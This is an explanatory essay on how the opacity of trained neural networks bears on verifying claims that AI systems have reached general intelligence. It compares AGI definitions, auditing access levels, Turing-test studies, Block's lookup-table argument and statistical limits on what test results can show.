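# How the opacity of neural networks affects the verification of claims to general intelligence

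## What is opaque about a trained network, and what does a claim of general intelligence assert?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. For most of the time since, it named a distant goal. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its model GPT-6 Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The model is a neural network, and it is opaque, meaning that nobody, including its makers, can simply read off from it how it produces its answers. How much this opacity affects attempts to check a claim of AGI depends on what exactly is hidden, from whom it is hidden, and what the person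 making the claim means by "AGI".

### A procedure that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It multiplies numbers that encode a text or an image by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. In a language model, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers (the architecture) and the measure of error that training should reduce (the objective). They do not choose the weights, which start out as random numbers. A large model has many billions of them.

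Training corrects them. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", and the network, given the first five words, assigns "Lima" a probability of 2%. The training program computes an error, which is larger the lower that probability is. For every weight it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise the error or lower it, and it shifts each weight a little in the direction that helps. If $w$ stands for all the weights together and $L(w)$ for the error on a batch of examples, one step of training replaces $w$ with

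$$w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

where $\nabla L(w)$, the gradient, is the list of those sensitivities, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program does this over and over, on an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training may reward whole answers instead of single words, but the weights still move by small corrections.

Engineers never write down a rule about capitals or addition. If the finished network adds two four-digit numbers correctly, it might carry digits from column to column as schoolchildren do, or it might combine memorized sums using a method no textbook describes. The engineers have every weight and can rerun the computation as often as they like. The weights determine what the network does with an input, but none of them is labeled "carry the one", and the same weights take part in many unrelated tasks.

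### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People who call AI a "black box" often conflate several complaints. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three of them in a discussion of spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems. First, companies and states keep some systems secret. Second, some systems are open to inspection, but most of the people they affect lack the technical training to understand them. Third, some opacity comes from the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they run, and it prevents even specialists from understanding them.

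The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines opacity more exactly in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on its justification. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and detailed for any human, or group of humans, to reproduce or understand in practice. A review of his earlier book *Extending Ourselves* mentions another source of opacity, the absence of an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs, which is closer to the case of neural networks. Nobody wrote the procedure that a trained network follows, whereas scientists wrote the equations in a typical weather simulation, and the only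 part they cannot follow is the computation.

It is not obvious whether networks are opaque in the essential sense, because the definition depends on which elements are relevant. No person will ever inspect billions of weights one at a time, but they may not need to, just as a mechanic can understand an engine without following each molecule of petrol. Humphreys allows that relevance varies, since one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as a necessary part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to keep. If someone finds a short and accurate description of a network's procedure, much of the opacity will go away, but if no such description exists, the network will remain opaque to human beings.

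A company could end the secrecy by publishing its weights, training data and records. Publication would not make anyone an expert, but outsiders could then hire experts to examine what was published. The opacity that comes from scale and form would remain, since the company's own engineers face it every day. Any essential opacity would also remain, because by definition no disclosure can remove it. A developer who answers a request for information with "nobody understands how these models work" may be right about the computation, but that does not justify withholding a list of the training data.

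Testers also have different degrees of access to a system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access than they usually get, and they distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets a tester inspect and alter a model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer made the system, such as training data, code, logs and internal test results. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, for example when a tester can see the probabilities from which a model picks its words.

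*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so a tester may have every weight of a model and still not know whether the test questions were in that data. Conversely, a complete archive of the training data does not show what the weights compute. Both kinds of access remove secrecy but not the opacity that comes from scale, although researchers need white-box access to begin working on that problem.

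### Four definitions and what it would take to check them

This opacity hinders verification only if the check needs something that is hidden, and that depends on what the claim asserts. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several leading definitions and concludes that they measure different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one. It tests them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met only a performance-based definition, not those based on a psychological profile or on learning efficiency. One person did all of the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve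 little weight today, but the disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss.

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check a system against this definition, an outsider would need an inventory of paid work, a rule for weighting jobs, perhaps by hours or wages, and measurements of how well people do the jobs and how well the system does them without human help. This can all be done without looking inside the network, but some of it requires records that outsiders rarely see, such as the developer's and customers' logs of how often staff corrected the system's mistakes.

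The word "most" is also imprecise. A system that does every desk job but no nursing or plumbing might pass or fail depending on which jobs are counted. The definition does not state whether physical work counts, but in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also note that law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job, in which case economic records would understate what it can do. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new set of principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives AGI less prominence than the Charter did.

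François Chollet, a computer scientist formerly at Google, objects to judging intelligence by existing skill at all. He argues that a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can reach any level of skill at a chosen task and still end up with a system that cannot cope with the next one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they were not told about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. The formal definition also accounts for how much the tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. Chollet thinks of general intelligence as a spectrum and considers an absolute AGI unsound as a goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the series of ARC-AGI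 tests that Chollet began, nevertheless uses AGI as a threshold. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill with human efficiency.

To check a claim of this kind, a tester has to know how skilled the system became, how much practice it took, and what it started with. The tester can observe the skill and the practice by setting fresh tasks and counting attempts, but what the system started with depends on how it was made. To get around this, Chollet proposed tasks that presuppose only what people seem to be born with: a sense that objects persist and that some things act towards goals, and a grasp of small numbers and elementary geometry. Prior study should then help very little. But he added that testers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors, and only outside-the-box access can settle whether a given commercial model meets that condition.

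His formalism also separates the "intelligent system", which produces skills, from the "skill program", which is a frozen product. In his own example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished game-playing network is the skill program. On that reading, a test of a finished model measures intelligence only to the extent that the model learns during the test. The AI researcher Joscha Bach makes a related complaint in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet. Even a high test score would not answer this complaint, because it concerns the amount of training data the system needed.

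Morris and colleagues, by contrast, define AGI by performance and breadth alone. Leaving out systems with no AI, their performance scale starts at "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The next levels are "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). They class a system's breadth as either narrow or general, where a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated ChatGPT and its competitors as of September 2023 "Emerging AGI" and suggested that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by the term.

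Checking a claim of Competent AGI takes black-box access, a battery of cognitive tasks, and, for each task, a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. The definition does not supply the battery. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* noted that the DeepMind proposal left open which tasks to use, how many of them would make a system general, and how to establish the human comparison. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would replace the proposal's two-valued scale of breadth with five levels. A fully transparent system would be just as hard to place on the scale until someone finished designing the test, so opacity is not the cause of these problems.

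*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a finished definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores, into ten components worth 10% each. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Those models date from 2023 and 2025, so their scores are no guide to the systems behind the present claims. The equal weights are useful because a system that excels at everything else but retains nothing cannot score above 90%.

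The authors stress that anyone can set these tasks by hand, so black-box access is enough, provided the tester can return later to check what the system has retained. Developers' published results are less helpful. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complains that many of these results give a single accuracy figure for each benchmark without showing which types of question the model got wrong. Testers need that breakdown when the definition consists of a profile.

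Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, propose another profile, with ten somewhat different faculties, private test questions and an independent third party to verify the tasks and results. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare with adults who are skilled at the task in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult. A system that programs better than 70% of people who finished school could still be far worse than the median programmer, so the term "human-level" means little unless the comparison group is specified.

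Burnell and colleagues also want testers to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it that sets its tools and memory. This is like judging a person to be more intelligent because they have a calculator.

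### What a system does and how it does it

Nearly all of these definitions, read literally, call for performance claims, which are claims about what a system can do. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, and Burnell and colleagues follow it. A mechanism claim is about how a system does what it does. ARC Prize makes both kinds of claim in its report on how the model Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which is a performance claim. It also writes that Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic world models, which is a mechanism claim if taken literally.

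Outsiders can check the action count. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and it then counted Astra's actions. Critics could dispute the baseline, which excludes players who failed to finish the level, or the harness, since the 96% comes from only one of the two harnesses ARC Prize used for its main scores. But these disputes are about counting, and another group with black-box access and the same games could repeat the measurement.

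The main evidence for the world models is a set of notes that Astra wrote while playing, in a terse shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize presents the world models as observed behaviour. The notes were observed, and ARC Prize prints samples of them, but the claim that Astra has a model of the game goes further. It means that something in the system represents the rules and that Astra chooses its moves by consulting that representation. The notes make this plausible, especially since in one of the harnesses they are what Astra carries forward as it plays. They don't prove it, because a person can keep tidy notes and still play by feel. An experimenter could replace a rule in the notes with a false one and see whether Astra makes the matching mistakes. If it did, that would show that the notes affect its play, but not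 what happens between reading them and choosing a move.

The two kinds of claim are not always clearly separate. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to find out whether systems have the underlying abilities that humans have, because a machine might pass more general tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. This is partly a claim about mechanism, though their evidence consists of answers to questions. Morris and colleagues insist on capabilities, but they concede in a footnote that research into the insides of networks may one day allow measures of process, and that future definitions of AGI might use them.

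People who deny that a system is intelligent make mechanism claims just as often. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that popular exams cannot distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that shows flexible ability. If she is right, a high score is not evidence that a model reasons or that it regurgitates. Similarly, the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" correctly describes the objective that engineers chose for the first stage of training, but leaves open what procedure the weights learned to implement to predict so well.

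## Does general intelligence depend on what happens inside a system, or only on what it does?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way to discuss machine thought without settling what goes on inside a machine. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to answer because neither "machine" nor "think" is clearly defined. He replaced it with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing asked how well the interrogator could tell the players apart if a machine took the man's place. In the version now usually called the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

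The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that Turing's 1950 paper already considers learning algorithms whose designers might not understand their behaviour. The opacity of today's neural networks would therefore probably not have led Turing to abandon his test.

### Machines that pass for people

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often mistake this for the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate prediction. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) sets a harder standard, requiring that judges do no better than chance. Three AI systems met it when suitably prompted.

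UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study in which nearly 500 people took part in five-minute chats and, in a replication, fifteen-minute ones. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it as the human in 73% of games. A flawless imitator would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. Since they chose GPT-4.5 over real people more often than that, they must have had a mistaken idea of how people chat. Without the character instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36%. Its weights had not changed, and removing a paragraph of instructions presumably did not halve its intelligence. Benjamin Bergen, the study's coauthor, says that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

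He also suspected that the models could appear human but could not work out for themselves how to do it. A later experiment in Finland counts against this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

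With so few games, the margin of error is wide, and the data are also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The judges' reasons are more informative. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether an imitator can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the outcome depends on the judges as well as the machine. The medium also affects the outcome. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments on nine systems that converse in speech, and none passed.

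Imitation is at least somewhat related to ability. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), language models tried to imitate one another, and the resulting ranking broadly agreed with the ranking from conventional benchmarks. But arguing from behaviour to general intelligence requires a wider range of behaviour than chat.

### The argument from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) offer a wider range and answer yes. The four authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing-test study) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. An earlier essay in Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made the same claim and compared the leading language models to ENIAC,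 the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They deny that it requires perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like architecture, since no person is perfect or knows everything. They weigh the evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego, instead of relying on one decisive test. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and they count success in the imitation game as evidence for it. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models of early 2026 met both. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary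 scientific breakthroughs, and they do not base their argument on it because hardly any human would qualify either.

They answer the objection that nobody knows how the models work by arguing that people judge one another without knowing how each other's brains work. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets problems and asks questions rather than scanning the pupil's brain. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a pupil solves every kind of fraction problem, the best explanation is that the pupil understands fractions. Turing had replied to his own critics in much the same way. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the only way to be sure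 that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people get around this difficulty with a polite convention that everyone thinks.

Leon Bergen concedes that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems, and he thinks this lack of understanding matters more as the systems become more capable. He and his coauthors do not think it undermines their conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also turn some claims about mechanism into claims about performance. Critics often say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On that definition, anyone with black-box access can look for a world model by asking what-if questions. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument,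 which their article does not address. Searle imagined a person who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

### A table of every conversation

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His argument does not depend on rejecting computation as such. Suppose programmers write out every conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length and store a sensible next reply for each. The machine would pass any test of that length only by matching the conversation so far to an entry and printing the stored reply. Any intelligence on display would belong to the programmers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described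 a similar machine in 1956.

The table would be absurdly large. Take an exchange of only 500 characters, or roughly 90 words, and allow 30 symbols: the alphabet, a space and three punctuation marks. Each character multiplies the number of possible exchanges by 30, so the table needs

$$30^{500} = 10^{500 \times \log_{10} 30} \approx 10^{738}$$

entries. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom could store one entry, the table would still need $10^{658}$ universes. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, and the programmers might leave them out. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which makes each letter about as hard to predict as a coin toss, given the letters before it. On that estimate there are still about $2^{500}$, or $10^{150}$, sensible exchanges of this length. The shorter table would also fail as soon as an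 interrogator typed some gibberish.

No existing chatbot is Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes, which is far too small to hold a list of sensible replies to almost anything people type. If the model can give such replies, it must compute most of them by a much more compact procedure. This follows from the size of the file, so nobody has to examine the weights to establish it.

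Even if a system follows a procedure to reach correct answers, that procedure may not be general. For example, a complete table of sums for pairs of 20-digit numbers would need $10^{40}$ entries. The method children learn for addition needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry from the previous column. This method also uses a lookup table, but it reuses the table for every column, so looking things up doesn't rule out a general procedure. A system could also use something between these two methods, such as a large collection of partial rules. One rule might handle columns without carries and another might handle carries that travel a few columns, while memorized sums fill some of the gaps. Such a collection could easily fit in a network. It could also pass almost any random test, because only about one in 15,000 random 20-digit sums has a carry that continues through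 five or more further columns.

In the same discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the size of the table beside the point. He writes that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question, and he adds that language models prove it can be smaller than the universe. That claim about language models assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. But his main point holds against anyone who defines intelligence as the right behaviour, since a definition has to cover impossible machines as well as real ones. It is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because an impossible machine is not a serious rival explanation of how a real chatbot answers questions, although a large collection of partial rules is.

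### Other people and other machines

Maudlin's second objection concerns the comparison with other people. Someone who judges that a stranger is intelligent relies on the stranger's answers, but also on knowing that the stranger is a human with an ordinary brain. Maudlin compares this to recognizing fruit in a grocery store, where a quick glance is enough unless the shopper learns that many people have worked hard to make things that only look like fruit.

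A short calculation supports him. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system has a general ability and $R$ the hypothesis that it runs on partial rules. By Bayes' theorem, a passed exam changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(R \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system with general ability passes an exam 90% of the time and a system with partial rules passes 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the candidate has general ability. If the candidate is a person and those odds started at 99 to 1, they rise to 297 to 1. If the candidate is a machine and they started at 1 to 9, they rise only to 1 to 3. An examiner can therefore apply the same standard to both and rightly be convinced only in the person's case.

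But the same arithmetic limits what Maudlin can conclude. Passing five independent exams of this kind would multiply the machine's odds by 243, to 27 to 1. Behaviour can therefore still support a claim to general intelligence from an unfavourable starting point, though the argument depends heavily on whether the exams are independent. If one collection of partial rules is enough to pass all five, the later passes add little evidence.

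In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) accuses them of treating people and language models as two equal black boxes, a symmetry he calls fictitious. He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which the concept of intelligence comes, whereas language models are things that people designed and built. Their operating principle, the statistical optimization of word prediction, is known, even if the network's complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an answer. In his view, this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they are also intelligent.

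Each person knows from their own case what it is like to think something through, and other people have the same kind of brain and grew up in a similar way. Because of this shared background, a person's answers on one topic are a fair guide to what that person can do elsewhere. A language model shares none of that biology, so a tester cannot assume that its answers on one topic are as good a guide to its other abilities.

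The claim that the mechanism is known is much weaker. Vannacci describes the training objective, which doesn't tell us what procedure the weights learned. *Against LLM Reductionism* cites small networks that learned fully general algorithms when trained on simple forms of addition. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a step of a task. Word prediction explains why training kept some weights and changed others, much as natural selection explains why people have the brains they have, but neither explains how the model or the brain answers a particular question.

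Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but would require evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". It is hard to see how any physical system could meet this condition. If neuroscientists one day gave a complete account of the brain, people would fail it too. Vannacci could answer that people set the standard for intelligence and so do not need to pass, but then its known mechanism is not what disqualifies the machine.

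The philosopher Edward Feser defends a position that no discovery about a network's weights could refute. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that Chen and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that a mere simulation would qualify, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. He says intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from those propositions to others. Following Searle, he argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. He therefore sees no need to look for the best explanation of the evidence, just as nobody weighs evidence about whether a stage magician performs real magic, because everyone knows what kind of methods magicians use.

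But a magician knows how the trick works because he devised or learned it, whereas the engineers did not devise the procedure in a network's weights. Feser would presumably reply that the procedure is computation, whatever its details. If so, his argument does not depend on opacity. He would consider a perfectly transparent network just as unintelligent, and no test or audit could show whether he was right.

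In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discuss an experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they contained people. The birds went on to sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and his coauthors think it would be a mistake to credit them with abstraction on that basis. They also cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

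This difference in behaviour is a good reason not to infer a shared process from matching scores. Researchers found it by choosing harder cases, without examining the inside of a network. A process that differs from the human one may still be general, so a different process counts against general intelligence only if it makes the models fail somewhere, for example by making them overconfident. The study predates the systems that companies now present as AGI, so someone would have to repeat it on those.

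*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives another example of why human-like output is weak evidence of a human-like mind. It calls the step from one to the other the "ascription fallacy". The example is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments, which some researchers have offered as a model of human cognition. The paper reports that other language models matched human behaviour about as closely without that training, when given a description of how the task works. Machines can also resemble each other superficially. In the experiments in which models imitated one another, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost impossible to tell from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in some conditions, although the two are separate networks with different weights.

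*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for claims about a model's cognition and illustrates them with a test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone moves it to the green one while he is away, and the model must say where he will look for it. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring the model's answers to this story and to variations of it. If the cupboards have transparent doors, for example, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, but a model that merely recognizes a familiar story will still answer "blue". Such variations narrow down the explanations, but the evidence remains indirect. Representational evidence consists of signs that the network's internal activity encodes what Maxi believes. Mechanistic evidence, which shows how the network arrives at its answer, is the strongest, but it is scarce because it requires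 access to the weights. Behavioural evidence dominates for every ability the survey covers.

### Which definitions make the inside relevant

If general intelligence is defined only by performance, what happens inside a system has no bearing on whether it is generally intelligent. OpenAI's Charter, the DeepMind levels and the starting definition in the Nature comment all define it this way. So does *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, not as a single underlying capacity. Under these definitions, Block's table might well count as generally intelligent if anyone could build one large enough. Defenders of the definitions can accept that result because nobody will ever build such a table.

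Chollet's definition makes a system's history relevant. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who needed one year. Chollet would agree, but he would rate the faster learner as more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. Block's table would score very low on this measure, because its programmers supplied everything it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what happens inside a system only insofar as they ask about its underlying abilities.

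Block and Maudlin both hold that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside a system, but they would need to know different things about it. Block's example excludes systems that work like the table, and the size of the file is enough to rule out a pure table. The example doesn't settle how different from the table a system must be to count as intelligent. Maudlin requires that a system do something "appropriately similar" to what people do, but he admits that nobody understands how people do it, so full white-box access to a model would supply only half of his comparison. There may also be no single thing to compare. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the Nature comment, describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities. If that is right, a machine could have some of them by human-like means and others by quite different means.

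Even under a performance definition, how a system works internally can still matter as evidence. "Almost all cognitive tasks" covers far more tasks than anyone will ever test, so a claim of AGI always includes untested ones. For example, someone who knew that a machine added by the column method could be confident about sums it had never seen, but someone who had only a long record of its correct sums would have to guess whether it could handle a carry that runs through ten columns.

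## Why does passing many tests not show that an ability is general?

Suppose a tester who cannot see inside an adding machine gives it 300 sums, and it gets every one right. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails a sum picked at random from the same source. If the sums are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is

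$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

This 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the machine failed more often than that, 300 straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. When a machine passes all $n$ tasks, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so passing a short test proves much less. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can work out the laws of invented universes, had only two completed runs in one of its conditions. Both succeeded, but the 95% interval for the success rate is 34% to 100%.

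The bound also assumes that the results are independent. If the 300 tasks are 30 puzzles in ten versions each, and a machine that solves one version always solves the other nine, the tester has only 30 independent results. The bound then rises to almost 10%.

The bound also applies only to tasks from the same source as the test. For example, a machine might fail whenever a carry has to run through five or more further columns. Such carries are so rare in random 20-digit sums that the machine would have a 98% chance of a perfect score on 300 of them. The tester's conclusion would be correct, since the machine fails on far fewer than 1% of random sums, but the machine would still fail on every sum with a long carry.

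Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) apply this to exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, should score about 95% on another such sample. Concluding anything about other tasks from that score requires a further assumption. They point out that nobody concludes that a program understands vision because it classifies X-rays well.

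A claim of general intelligence covers almost all cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed way to sample them. Testers could weight tasks by hours of paid work, which would favor tasks such as writing email, or by all waking hours, which would favor tasks such as talking with relatives. A system could do well on one set of tasks and badly on the other. Even with an agreed set, a 1% failure rate could mean that a system occasionally fails at every kind of task or that it cannot do 1% of the tasks at all.

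### What engineers know about cases they never tried

A chip that adds two 64-bit numbers can receive $2^{128}$ different pairs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so no manufacturer tests them all. In the simplest design, engineers build a small unit that adds one column. Its input is two binary digits and a carry, which gives only eight cases, and the engineers can check every one. They then show that if each unit adds its column correctly and passes the right carry to the next, the whole sum must be right. This argument covers every pair, including those that carry through sixty columns.

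The argument needs a specification, which is a statement of what each part should do. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that people trust traditional systems because engineers can prove properties of them and know their limits. This slightly overstates the case, since a specification may be wrong and a factory may build the chip badly, but engineers still know what they are assuming about the untested cases. They have no description of a trained network's parts to check one at a time, so their evidence about untested cases is the results of tested ones and a guess about how similar the two are.

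Sifakis mentions safety-critical work that tolerates about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, a rate he says AI components cannot currently achieve. Establishing that rate through testing alone would take about $3 \times 10^8$ hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Testers could finish sooner by running many copies at once, but they would need the same total hours, under conditions similar to those of future service.

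### Why exams work for people

Employers and universities can learn a good deal about a person from a few hours of exams, even though nobody has a specification for a person either. One reason is that psychologists find that people who do well on one test tend to do well on many others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the usual three-level model of these correlations: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

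The correlations make it possible to predict how a person will do on tests they have not taken. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test should score about one above average on another. That prediction is loose, but the average of ten such tests would correlate at 0.67 with an eleventh. Ten tests therefore give a better prediction than one, though never a certain one.

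These figures describe differences between people. An ability that everybody has cannot correlate with anything, because people don't vary in it. For example, almost every adult can remember this morning's conversation. An examiner who infers from a good algebra score that a candidate could learn a job is assuming that the candidate has this kind of memory, which the algebra exam never measured. That assumption is safe for people, but a machine may be able to do the algebra without having the ability at all.

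In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. For example, when a psychologist reads out a short list of words and asks a person to repeat it in alphabetical order, the person has to hold the list in mind. A language model still has the words in its input while it answers, so the same question may measure something else.

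### Do models' scores go together?

Models' scores do correlate, and strongly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores filled in. They found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks those models shared. Their prediction method in essence gives each model two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and each benchmark two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and estimates the score, after a transformation that keeps it between 0 and 100%, from

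$$u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2$$

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known benchmark scores, their method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points when the method used five known scores per model and otherwise only data from before that model's release. They also cite Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models, in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 benchmarks.

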